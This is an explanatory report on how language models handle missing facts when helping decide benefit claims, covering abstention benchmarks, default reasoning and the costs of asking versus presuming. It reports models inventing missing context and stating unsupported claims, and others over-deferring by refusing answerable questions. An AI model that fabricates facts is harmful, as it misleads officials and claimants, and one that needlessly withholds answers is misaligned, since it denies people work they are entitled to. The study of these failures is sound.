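The basic system prompt told the model that it was an advisory assistant and supplied the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71 percent of the question parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so on 90 percent. Mohammadi then added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The rates fell to 0 percent for Haiku and 6 percent for Llama.

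Haiku still answered every covered part. Llama withheld an answer on 7 percent of the covered parts, up from 1 percent, which is a mild form of over-deferral.

Haiku had also judged all the answers, including its own. When Mohammadi replaced it with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates before the instruction rose to 85 and 93 percent and the rates after it rose to 2 and 9 percent. The large drop therefore did not depend on using Haiku as the judge. The pilot is still very small, with 30 cases by a single author, and neither of the two models it tested is a frontier model.

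Even with the instruction, the stronger judge also found added claims in 17 percent of the covered parts for Haiku and 19 percent for Llama. Often the model had stated something more firmly than the material did, for example by turning a score that "most programmes require" into the score needed. The same error could do harm in a benefit claim. If the care worker wrote that she could probably manage some desk work, a model might record it as an established fact that she can.

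### Visible gaps and hidden gaps

Both prompts included instructions for handling missing information, so the difference in results probably comes from how hard the gaps were to find. In Mohammadi's test, the user's question names each part, so the model only has to check whether a short text covers the surcharge, the cost of care and the family. In the Korean test, the question is always whether the patient is eligible, so the model must identify the line of treatment as relevant from a long guideline before it can detect that it is missing. If the model doesn't identify a fact as required, an instruction to withhold a decision when required facts are missing has no effect.

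The error analysis by Seo and colleagues fits this explanation. Models made many mistakes by ignoring the subheadings that specify the purpose of treatment, such as maintenance or palliative care. The same regimen can appear under several purposes with different conditions. The requirement that only designated institutions may prescribe certain immune drugs appeared only in footnotes, and most models missed it every time.

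Footnotes may also explain why the scores differ so much by cancer type. The models recognized 79 percent of incomplete cervical cases, 64 percent of ovarian ones and 17 percent of uterine ones. Seo and colleagues attribute the low uterine score to more complex rules. But uterine and ovarian regimens both average 4.5 conditions, so the number of conditions can't be the whole reason. The uterine rules do contain the longest individual lists, with up to 11 conditions for a combination that includes an immune drug.

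A longer prompt explained the guideline's levels and told the model to verify each condition step by step at the right level, but it did not significantly change any model's accuracy. If the models had merely not known where to look, this prompt should have helped at least somewhat. Its description of the document may have been too general to lead them to a particular footnote, or they may have found the conditions and assumed they were met. A better test would give the model a correct list of conditions for each regimen along with the same incomplete file. If it still approved the patient, poor reading of the guideline could not be the reason.

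A study of three smaller models supports the distinction between visible and hidden problems. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave the models factual questions with five retrieved passages and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. The models answered at most 3 percent of the time when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6 percent of the time when one passage had a false name or number in place of the true one. Those answers usually repeated the false detail. Asking the models to reason about sufficiency first made little difference. The parallel with the Korean files is loose, because those files were incomplete but contained nothing false. In both cases, though, the model had material that looked sufficient.

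So in the care worker's case, an instruction to defer is more likely to be effective if the prompt also lists ability to work as something the file must show. SPEC's checklist does roughly this.

### Training sets the starting point

Training gives a model some tendency to answer or hold back before it sees any system prompt. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 20 models with 20 sets of questions. It counts how often a model declines to give a definite answer when it should, for example because the question has a false premise, has no known answer or lacks context. One example is a question about how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram and the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight.

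Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less on average than the models they were built from, and they often invented the missing context. Sometimes their written reasoning contained doubts, but they still gave a definite answer. These models all date from early 2025 or before, but the finding resembles the later Colorado result in which reasoning techniques pushed GPT 5.2 back toward deciding.

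Kirichenko and colleagues also compared versions of one open model saved after successive stages of training. Its ability to notice missing context fell sharply in the first stage, which trained it on examples of good answers. They suggest that these examples include too few questions with missing details. A model that has mostly seen questions with answers would learn to supply one.

Training can also improve abstention, according to *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (September 2026). An agency that buys access to a finished model can't easily retrain it, but it can write a system prompt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a prompt describing when not to answer made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more needless abstentions. They doubt that such a prompt teaches a model to reason about uncertainty.

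### Withholding a decision for the wrong reason

An answer of "inconclusive" helps an adjudicator only if it comes with the right question to ask. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can supply that question. Its 2,020 finance questions are in English and Chinese, and some lack a premise needed for the answer, such as the applicable accounting standard. In one version of the test, "none of the above" replaces the original answer. The researchers scored whether the model chose it and, for eight open models, whether the explanation identified the missing premise.

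GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose "none of the above" on 89 percent of the English questions but identified the missing premise on only 21 percent. On the Chinese questions, the figures were 85 and 1 percent. Fin-R1-7B, a small finance model, identified the missing premise most often, on 42.5 percent of the English questions. The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the gap, since a model can reach "none of the above" by rejecting the other options without identifying what is missing.

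A model can also withhold decisions because it is cautious about everything. In October 2025 tests reported in *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o missed only 4 percent of the cases in which it should have refused to answer. But it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered, and it often misidentified the defect in the text. If such a model handled benefit claims, it would appear to perform very well on incomplete files but would send many unnecessary questions to claimants whose files were complete.

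### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models withhold answers much more readily, at least on some tasks. In November, *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models that use tools to answer questions about satellite images. The models could answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and in 36 runs that was correct. The table shows how often some of the models gave that answer, including on two kinds of question that called for a real answer: recognizing something in the imagery and computing a result.

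| Model | Evidence insufficient (of 36 runs) | Recognition questions | Computable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 36 | 42.9% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol came close to the ideal, rarely withholding an answer when they should have given one. GPT-6 Astra identified every case of insufficient evidence but also gave up on more than a third of the recognition questions, usually after two tool calls and mostly without viewing an image. In a benefit claim, a model that did this would answer "inconclusive" without opening the doctor's letter.

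Gemini 3 Flash was also tested in the Korean study, where it withheld a decision in 55 percent of the incomplete cases, compared with only 14 percent of the runs with insufficient evidence here. This is more evidence that a model's default depends on the task.

A test from October gives a less favorable picture of the newer models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, allowed them to abstain, and then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, ChatGPT Astra abstained 63 percent of the time and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. How often a model abstained depended much more on which model it was than on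 whether the correct answer was listed. Some abstentions may have been appropriate even when the correct answer was listed, because the model may have lacked the knowledge to identify it.

Neither test involves a legal file. They suggest that the newest models do not usually fill in every missing fact, as the Colorado models did, and that an agency should now test for deferring too often as carefully as it tests for filling gaps.

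### Behavior that the prompt leaves out

Even if a model handles gaps well without an instruction, the next version may not. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to behavior that a developer wants but has not written down. They listed 20 desired behaviors for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice (for example, warning travelers about the weather) and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the behaviors for its task and omitted the other ten.

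In 41.1 percent of cases, the model showed a behavior at least 98 percent of the time even though the prompt omitted it. That share fell to 22.9 percent for behaviors that applied only under certain conditions. An instruction to ask about ability to work when the file does not mention it would be conditional in this way. After a model update, 5.9 percent of the omitted behaviors became more than 20 percent less reliable, almost twice the share for behaviors stated in the prompt. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

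These figures concern developers' wishes about how a model should behave, not facts missing from a case. Lou and Shin (2026) confuse the two in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, where they cite 41.1 percent as the rate at which models silently assume values for omitted facts and answer anyway. In the original study, the number measures success, so higher is better.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how many outputs a developer must read to discover an unwritten fault. To have a probability *s* of finding it, the number is

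N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n),

where *r* is the share of inputs to which the behavior is relevant, *v* is the share of those in which the model gets it wrong, and *n* is the chance that the reader notices. Suppose that one claim file in twenty says nothing about ability to work, that the model wrongly presumes it in half of those, and that a reviewer notices one time in five. An agency would have to review about 600 ordinary files to have a 95 percent chance of discovering the problem. If it instead wrote test files with that gap and checked for it specifically, both *r* and *n* would be 1, and five files would be enough.

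A single round of tests doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same answers later, either. In earlier runs of his pilot, using the setting that is supposed to minimize randomness, Mohammadi ran one case ten times in a day and got the same verdict nine times. Less than a week later he ran it three more times and got the opposite verdict each time.

Yang and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19 percent as they specified more behaviors in the prompt, because the models struggled to follow long lists. An agency may therefore do better to focus its instructions on the few missing facts that most often change a decision.

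### What the laboratories advise

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on when a model should assume and when it should ask. OpenAI's most general guidance is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as a formal framework for model behavior. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate.

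OpenAI's advice to developers is more specific and differs by model. For ambiguous questions, the *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* suggests telling the model to ask up to three clarifying questions or to present two or three interpretations with clearly labeled assumptions. The *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* includes sample wording that tells the model to favor progress and to ask a question only if the missing information would "materially change the answer or create meaningful risk". For the newest models, *Using GPT-6.2* recommends telling the model to make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" and state them, and to stop for decisions the user has to make or before irreversible actions.

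Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* gives similar advice. Its suggested wording tells the model to pause only for a destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input that only the user can provide.

These rules suit someone who is writing software or a report and can correct a wrong guess. How they apply to the care worker is unclear. Whether she can work would change the outcome, so the GPT-5.5 wording favors asking. The GPT-6.2 wording might instead lead the model to draft an approval and state its assumption, since a draft is reversible until an official signs it. Anthropic's exception for input that only the user can provide is also hard to apply, because the user is the agency's official and only the claimant knows about her back.

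A developer can give the model a tool for sending a question while it continues with work that does not depend on the answer, an idea from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 guidance that would carry over well. In the care worker's case, the model could finish checking her reason for leaving while the agency asks what work she can do.

Stating an assumption is also less useful if it comes too late. Under the July rubric in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a model that carries out tasks fails if it silently proceeds with a default or if it takes a consequential action and adds a warning afterward. By that standard, a note about the care worker's ability to work would have to reach the official before the payment goes out.

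OpenAI and Anthropic both leave developers some control over whether the model asks or assumes. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI advises developers to tell the model when to ask about an important ambiguity. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* says that vague instructions often lead Claude to make assumptions based on industry best practices, which may not fit the task. If a prompt doesn't define ability to work, for example, Claude could easily apply another state's definition.

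## When is silence evidence that a requirement is met?

An operator who writes a default into the prompt has to decide which facts a model can safely presume. Under the Colorado prompt, the model was to presume that a claimant could work unless there was a statement to the contrary. How reliable that presumption is depends on how the agency put the file together. Silence is good evidence that a claimant can work if she would almost certainly have mentioned being unable to, but it is hardly any evidence if nobody asked her and she didn't know that it mattered.

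### The logic of "unless stated otherwise"

Researchers in artificial intelligence were already writing programs that reasoned this way in the 1970s. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978), traced many of them to one pattern: "In the absence of any information to the contrary, assume..." He then made the pattern precise as a rule about failed deduction. For ability to work, the rule would be:

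> If the program cannot deduce from the file that the claimant is unable to work, it concludes that the claimant is able to work.

One of Reiter's examples, a travel program that assumes a customer lives in Palo Alto, shows why the word "deduce" matters. The lack of a recorded hometown for John Doe doesn't justify the assumption, because the program may have his employer's location and a rule that people live in the same city as their employer. It must first try to deduce his hometown and fail. The Colorado prompt's exception is narrower, since only an explicit statement triggers it. If a file mentioned that a claimant would spend all of March in hospital, Reiter's rule would block the presumption for March, but a literal reading of the prompt would not.

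Even Reiter's rule would presume that the care worker is able to work, because nobody can deduce from a back injury that she isn't.

Programs need default rules because they can't always rule out every exception. *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (Reiter, 1979) uses the example of birds, which fly unless they are penguins, ostriches, fledglings or some other exception. A program that knows only that Tweety is a bird can't prove that Tweety is none of these, so if it needed that proof, it could never conclude that Tweety flies. A default rule lets it reach that conclusion provisionally. The paper describes such conclusions as "beliefs which may well be modified or rejected by subsequent observations".

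Two defaults can also conflict. Suppose one instruction tells a model to treat a job loss as a layoff unless the file shows misconduct, and another tells it to assume misconduct unless the file shows a layoff. If the file shows neither, whichever instruction the model applies first decides the claim. Reiter considered default rules with this property unacceptable. A long system prompt written by several people could easily contain such a pair.

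### Is the file a complete list?

If an airline schedule shows no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York, a traveler concludes that there isn't one. A program makes the same inference under the **closed-world assumption**, which treats every statement the program cannot deduce as false. The assumption saves a lot of writing, because the airline doesn't have to list the pairs of cities it does not connect. But as Reiter points out, it "presumes perfect knowledge" of the subject. If the people compiling the schedule left out a flight to Chicago because they did not know whether it existed, the program would wrongly treat the omission as proof that there was none.

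Under the **open-world assumption**, a missing statement stays unknown. A deferring default treats an unstated fact in this way.

Programmers who translate laws into code often use a technique called negation by failure, in which a program accepts "not A" after trying and failing to prove A. Kowalski's *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989) discusses its use on the British Nationality Act 1981. The technique treats a list of conditions as complete whether or not anyone intended it to be. Kowalski proposes using it only where someone has explicitly declared the list complete. The Act makes such a declaration when it provides that nobody has the status of a Commonwealth citizen except under the Act.

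That declaration makes the law complete, but a presumption about a claimant also depends on a complete file. Even if a statute lists every disqualifying circumstance, the file might omit the one that applies to the care worker.

With negation by failure, the default also depends on which fact the programmer chooses to look for. If the care worker's file doesn't state whether she can work, a program that searches for proof that she is *unable* to work will treat her as able, while one that searches for proof that she is *able* will treat her as unable. The first programmer has created a presumptive default and the second an adverse one, perhaps without either noticing. The British Nationality Act guards against the adverse result for foundlings by deeming a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom to have been born there to a qualifying parent unless somebody shows the contrary. Code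 that treated unknown parents as not qualifying would refuse the child citizenship.

### Putting a number on silence

Probability can handle evidence that falls short of proof. Call a file *silent* if it contains nothing on whether the claimant meets a particular requirement. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent file hides a failure:

P(fails | silent) = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − m)]

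Here *f* is the share of all claimants who fail the requirement, *r* is the chance that the file shows a failure when there is one, and *m* is the chance that the file shows the requirement is met when it is.

Suppose 5 percent of claimants, or 50 out of 1,000, fail the requirement. If the files reveal 80 percent of failures and never confirm that anyone meets the requirement, 40 failures come to light and 960 files are silent. The other 10 failures make up 1.0 percent of the silent files. That share depends heavily on how often files reveal failures and how often they confirm that the requirement is met.

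| Failures that the file reveals | Met requirements that the file confirms | Silent files that hide a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 50% | 9.5% |
| 0% | 90% | 34.5% |

The top row shows the closed-world assumption under ideal conditions, where the file would always reveal an exception. In the middle row, nobody mentions the requirement. Presuming that it is met is still right 95 percent of the time, but only because 95 percent of claimants meet it. An agency could defend the presumption on that basis, but adding "unless stated otherwise" would not prevent any errors, because claimants who fail the requirement don't mention it either.

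In the last two rows, silence is evidence that the requirement is not met. Claimants who meet it often say so, while those who fail it never mention it, so failures make up a larger share of the silent files than of all files. In general, silence is evidence that a requirement is met only if *r* is greater than *m*, meaning that a failure is more likely to appear in the file than a success is.

*r* also falls when information is lost on the way to the model, as happened in Nevada's trials. If claimants report 80 percent of failures but the model receives only three-quarters of those reports, *r* falls to 60 percent, and the share of silent files with a failure doubles to 2.1 percent. An operator who chose the default after reading complete paper files would underestimate the risk.

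Instead of estimating *r* and *m* separately, an agency can contact the claimants in a random sample of silent files and count how many fail the requirement. This works only if the claimants answer truthfully.

### Who is silent, and why?

People who stand to gain or lose from a decision may choose what to mention. Two 1981 economics papers, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, model an extreme version of this. In Milgrom's model, a salesman has information about a product's quality and can report or conceal any of it, but he cannot lie. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

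Suppose there are five equally common grades of product and each salesman holds a certificate of his product's grade. If buyers assumed that an uncertified product was of average quality, grade 3, salesmen with grades 4 and 5 would show their certificates. The remaining products would then average grade 2, so salesmen with grade 3 would also gain by showing theirs. That would leave grades 1 and 2, and salesmen with grade 2 would gain in the same way. Only the worst products would then lack a visible certificate, so buyers are right to assume the worst about silence, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

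The reasoning of Milgrom's buyer doesn't justify an adverse default at a benefit agency. Milgrom's result requires that reporting takes no money or effort and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. Claimants often don't know which facts matter in law, and an agency usually can't tell a claimant who is hiding an illness from one who has none to report. Many claimants leave facts out without meaning to hide anything, so treating silence as an admission would deny benefits to many people who qualify.

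Some dishonest silence will remain, however. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose product test sometimes gives an inconclusive result. Sellers with good results report them, while those with bad results say nothing and pass for sellers whose tests were inconclusive. Sellers of bad products benefit because buyers can't assume that silence means bad quality. Likewise, a claimant who knows she cannot work can say nothing and pass for one who didn't realize she should mention her health.

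People also tend to trust silence too much. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people with private information disclosed it when it was favorable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. An adjudicator who never learns whether an approved claimant could really work gets no such feedback.

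How much an agency can infer from silence depends on who is silent. An employer that wants to contest a claim and knows of misconduct has a strong reason to report it. If that employer answers the agency's questions without mentioning misconduct, there probably wasn't any. The same employer's silence about the care worker's health today is very weak evidence that she can work, because the employer may not know. She does know, but she could lose the benefit by reporting that she can't work.

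### The injury changes the starting point

All the figures in the table start from a 5 percent failure rate, which would be the wrong rate for the care worker. Her calculation should use the rate among claimants whose files resemble hers. The overall rate could be about 5 percent if the rate were 40 percent among the 8 percent of claimants who left their jobs because of an injury and 2 percent among the rest.

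The 40 percent is invented, but it shows how much a known injury can matter. If 80 percent of failures appear in the files and ability is never confirmed in them, a silent file like hers belongs to someone who fails the requirement 12 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent before. If failures never appear in the files, the figure is 40 percent. If half of the injured claimants who can work say so and everyone else in the group says nothing, it rises to 57 percent, which makes the presumption more likely to be wrong than right.

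The injury could also make her less likely to report that she cannot work. She has already written that she resigned because she hurt her back, so she may feel she has told the agency everything it needs to know.

A presumption can therefore be reasonable for most claimants but bad for a group that the file identifies. The operator could narrow the exception by telling the model to presume ability unless the file contains a reason to doubt it, such as an injury, an illness or a resignation on health grounds. Only the 8 percent of claimants with such a reason would then be asked about their health.

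### Several presumptions at once

A presumption that looks safe alone can become risky in combination with others. If each of *n* presumptions is wrong in a fraction *q* of silent files, and the errors are independent, the share of files with at least one wrong presumption is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

Suppose each presumption is wrong in 3 percent of files. If a model presumes ability to work, availability, sufficient earnings and an active job search, at least one of the four presumptions is wrong in 11.5 percent of files. The longest list of conditions in the Korean cancer rules has 11 items, and a model that presumed all 11 were met would miss at least one failure in 28.5 percent of files.

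Failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since a bad back, for example, can stop someone from both working and looking for work. The share of files with at least one wrong presumption would stay at 3 percent if the same claimants failed every requirement, but it would rise to 12 percent with four presumptions and 33 percent with 11 if no claimant failed more than one. The actual share is somewhere in between, and an agency would have to measure it. Keeping it below 5 percent with 11 independent presumptions would require each to be wrong in no more than about 0.47 percent of files.

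### Can models tell a complete record from a partial one?

An operator might prefer to let the model judge when silence is good evidence. To do this, the model must recognize whether a record is complete. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CROWN-QA, a test of this ability in which each question asks about a fact missing from the record. The model must decide whether the fact's absence justifies the answer "no" or whether the answer is unknown.

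The core of the test is 2,500 pairs of records. Both records in a pair contain the same facts and come with the same question, but only one is complete for that question. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both records list the same three titles, none of which contains the phrase. In one record, the list is labeled the conference's "master index", so the right answer is "no". In the other, it is labeled the "highlights digest", which could easily have left the paper out, so the right answer is "unknown".

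The two possible errors are *over-closure*, answering "no" when the record is not complete enough to justify it, and *under-closure*, answering "unknown" when the record is complete enough to justify "no". Min and colleagues tested three fairly small models, two of them open-weight. Each cell in the table gives the over-closure rate, then the under-closure rate, in percent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
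|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about completeness | 37.2 / 21.6 | 76.0 / 0.9 | 40.8 / 11.8 |
| Rule stated | 26.9 / 13.2 | 44.6 / 5.4 | 13.3 / 19.6 |
| Rule, with step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 24.8 / 4.9 | 12.4 / 7.8 |
| Rule, "unknown" when in doubt | 13.0 / 30.6 | 31.0 / 6.8 | 12.1 / 21.7 |
| Rule, then a second look | 8.8 / 42.3 | 51.8 / 2.0 | 16.6 / 13.1 |
| Description of what the record covers | 20.4 / 14.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 | 13.3 / 11.0 |

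Without the rule, all three models made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors. Min and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly shift errors from one kind to the other. The clearest example is the second look, which made Qwen answer "unknown" much more often but made Gemma answer "no" more often. Their conclusion slightly understates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, which lowered both error rates for Gemma and Haiku compared with the rule alone.

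The conclusion is better supported for records that only hint at being partial, as "highlights digest" does. Under the four main prompts, the models correctly answered "unknown" for only 0 to 27.9 percent of these records, but answered 82.4 to 100 percent of the matching complete records correctly. Qwen did best on the partial records, with 57.7 percent after a second look, but its score on the complete records then fell to 53.8 percent. No combination of model and prompt averaged more than 59 percent across the two kinds of record, where random guessing would average 50 percent, so the models barely distinguished a digest from a master index.

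The models did far better when the record stated whether it was complete. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, each model got both answers right in at least 94.9 percent of those pairs, compared with at most 15.1 percent when only the type of source indicated completeness. This supports Kowalski's remedy of declaring completeness explicitly. A case file could include a line such as "The claimant answered all questions about her health for this week", so that the model would not have to guess from the name of the form.

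The models differed even more on real documents. When the question was about titles in conference proceedings and the prompt stated the rule, Qwen answered "unknown" every time, even when it had the full list. Gemma, given the same instruction, answered "no" almost every time, even when the list was partial. Testing a prompt on one of these models would therefore not show an agency how the prompt affects the other.

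Concluding from a silent file that no exception applies is the same kind of inference as in these questions. The question is now "Does anything prevent this claimant from working?" instead of "Did the conference publish this paper?", and a presumptive default sets the answer to "no". That answer follows from the file only if the file covers everything that could prevent her from working in the week she claims. A form about why she left her last job is closer to a partial record, such as a highlights digest. A doctor's letter about March could be complete for March and still give no information about May. The test includes mismatches like this, and the models handled them better than partial records.

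CROWN-QA is stricter than an agency needs to be. It marks "no" as wrong whenever the record is incomplete, whereas an agency might accept a 1 percent chance of error. The over-closure rate therefore does not measure how often a presumption would turn out false, but it does show that these models cannot be relied on to detect when a file is a poor basis for a presumption. Min and colleagues did not test any frontier models, which may do better.

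### How models handle rules with exceptions

Models also have to apply defaults correctly. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, most of them with examples such as birds that fly and Quakers who are pacifists. On the patterns that experts agree about, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the expected answer about 96 percent of the time. Most of the better models could infer that Tweety the bird flies and drop that conclusion when told that he doesn't.

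Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points among models that had scored above 75 percent without it, although two versions of GPT-4o improved. Some models began to apply a standard of strict proof, and some rejected a general rule because of exceptions to it. With a presumptive default, such errors would lead to needless deferrals. In the Colorado study, reasoning techniques had pushed GPT 5.2 toward deciding, so their effect seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

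The models also often failed to treat default conclusions as uncertain. Kirkpatrick and Sterken asked whether "Chuck is cute" *deductively* follows from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The correct answer was no, because the general statement allows for exceptions. Across the 28 models, only 25 percent of answers to questions of this kind were correct. Some models may just have been biased toward answering yes. But a model that treats "cats are cute" as "all cats are cute" might also treat "presume that claimants are able to work" as a fact about every claimant, and then include it in its reasons as an established finding.

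One of the 20 patterns resembles the care worker's situation. In it, blocks A and B are heavy, heavy blocks are on the table, and A may be an exception. The model must decide whether B is on the table, so the pattern tests only whether it ignores a doubt about a different block. None of the patterns tests what the model concludes about A.

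## When is assuming better than asking?

Asking a claimant a question takes staff time and delays the decision. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agency does, so the agency should check whether any would before it considers how likely each answer is.

### Could any answer change the outcome?

Doctors face the same problem with scoring systems, which give points for a patient's symptoms and history and recommend action when the total reaches a threshold. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when an incomplete record is still enough to make a decision. It finds the lowest possible total by giving every missing item its fewest possible points, and the highest by giving every missing item its most. The record is sufficient if both totals fall on the same side of the threshold, and insufficient if only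 the highest reaches it.

The CHADS₂ score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more add one point each, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke adds two. A total of 2 or more means high risk.

| What the record of a 65-year-old shows | Lowest total | Highest total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
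| An earlier stroke, nothing else | 2 | 5 | High risk |
| No medical history at all | 0 | 5 | Undetermined |
| No stroke, diabetes or heart failure, but nothing on blood pressure | 0 | 1 | Not high risk |

The same test works for a benefit claim if each requirement (earnings, reason for leaving and ability to work) counts for one point and the claimant needs all three. Someone who quit on a whim can get at most two points, so there is no need to ask whether they can work. The care worker already has two points and would get the third if she can work, so her answer decides the claim.

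Checking only the two extremes is enough here because each missing fact can only raise the total. In law, some facts can count both for and against a claimant, as the care worker's injury does. A program would then have to try every combination of answers, which means 16 for four missing yes-or-no facts. The "outcome" must also include the amount and duration of the benefit, because a fact can change the payment even if the claimant qualifies regardless. This can happen where the agency pays by the day, as California does when a claimant is ill for part of a week.

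### Models tend to fill in likely values

Watanabe and colleagues wrote 94 cases based on 16 scoring systems. The record was complete in 32 cases, incomplete but sufficient in 30, and insufficient in 32. They tested eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and gave each model only the cases for scoring systems it had first explained correctly. Ignorance of the rules therefore can't explain most of the errors.

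The basic prompt contained a question about whether the patient met the criterion, with "Unable to determine" as a possible answer. A second prompt added an instruction to think step by step. A third also included a warning that the user would go to prison over mistakes and an instruction to choose "Unable to determine" if unsure. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the eight models.

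| Prompt | Complete | Incomplete but sufficient | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.93–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 | 0.11–0.64 |
| Step by step | 0.96–1.00 | 0.79–1.00 | 0.36–0.73 |
| Step by step, with warning | 0.96–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.43–0.86 |

A physician analysed the 125 errors that the models made under the step-by-step prompt. In 102 of them, the model had supplied a plausible value for missing information. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was asked whether a patient's pancreatitis was severe, which requires three abnormal results out of eight. Four results were normal and four were missing. The model listed the missing results and wrote that three abnormal values among them would make the case severe, but still answered "Not met" because the known results were normal.

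Another 18 errors came from treating a case as undecidable just because information was missing. In one case, GPT-5.2 scored a newborn at 7 points, the threshold for "normal", without knowing the baby's muscle tone. Muscle tone could only add to the total, but the model answered that it could not determine the result.

Models and prompts that did better on insufficient records tended to do worse on sufficient ones, with a rank correlation of −0.45. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that reducing premature judgments "inevitably" increases needless deferral, but their scores don't support a claim that strong. With the warning prompt instead of the basic one, all eight models did better on insufficient records, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on sufficient ones. Part of the trade-off therefore seems to arise because some models are more cautious than others under any prompt.

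An operator could also have the model only mark each requirement as met, failed or missing, and have a few lines of ordinary code compute the range. That would have prevented both errors above, since each model had already identified what was missing. It wouldn't help if the model overlooked a requirement or marked a missing fact as met.

Gemini's reasoning about the pancreatitis patient may have been sensible. Perhaps three abnormal values out of four were unlikely. The benchmark marks the answer wrong because they were possible, but an agency that asked about every possibility would never finish a claim. For facts that can change the outcome, the agency has to decide how much chance of error to accept.

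### Weighing a wrong payment against a question

In 1970 Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, worked out when a machine should reject an input, meaning decline to classify it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which every error carries the same penalty and every rejection carries a smaller fixed one. If the penalty for rejecting is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) covers errors with unequal penalties. In that version, the machine should find the decision with the lowest expected loss and reject the input if that loss is greater than the penalty for rejecting.

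For a benefit agency, "rejecting" means asking. Let *p* be the chance that a claimant with a silent file fails the requirement, *G* the cost of a wrong grant, *D* the cost of a wrong denial and *A* the cost of an inquiry. If the inquiry always reveals the truth, the expected losses are:

- for granting, *p* × *G*
- for denying, (1 − *p*) × *D*
- for asking, *A*

The agency should grant, deny or ask, depending on which has the smallest expected loss. Let *p* be the probability that granting would be wrong, *G* the loss from a wrong grant, *D* the loss from a wrong denial, and *A* the loss from asking. Granting is better than asking when *p* is less than *A*/*G*, and denying is better than asking when *p* is greater than 1 − *A*/*D*.

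Suppose a wrong grant and a wrong denial each cost $2,000, and asking costs $60. Assuming that the claimant meets the requirement is then better than asking if the chance of failure is below 60/2,000, or 3 percent. Denying without asking would make sense only if that chance were above 97 percent. In the earlier example of 1,000 claimants, the chance of failure when a file didn't mention the requirement was 1.0 percent if files reveal most failures, 5 percent if nobody mentions the requirement, and 9.5 percent if half of those who meet it say so.

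| Chance of failure | Loss from granting | Loss from denying | Loss from asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | $20 | $1,980 | $60 | Presume and grant |
| 5% | $100 | $1,900 | $60 | Ask |
| 9.5% | $190 | $1,810 | $60 | Ask |

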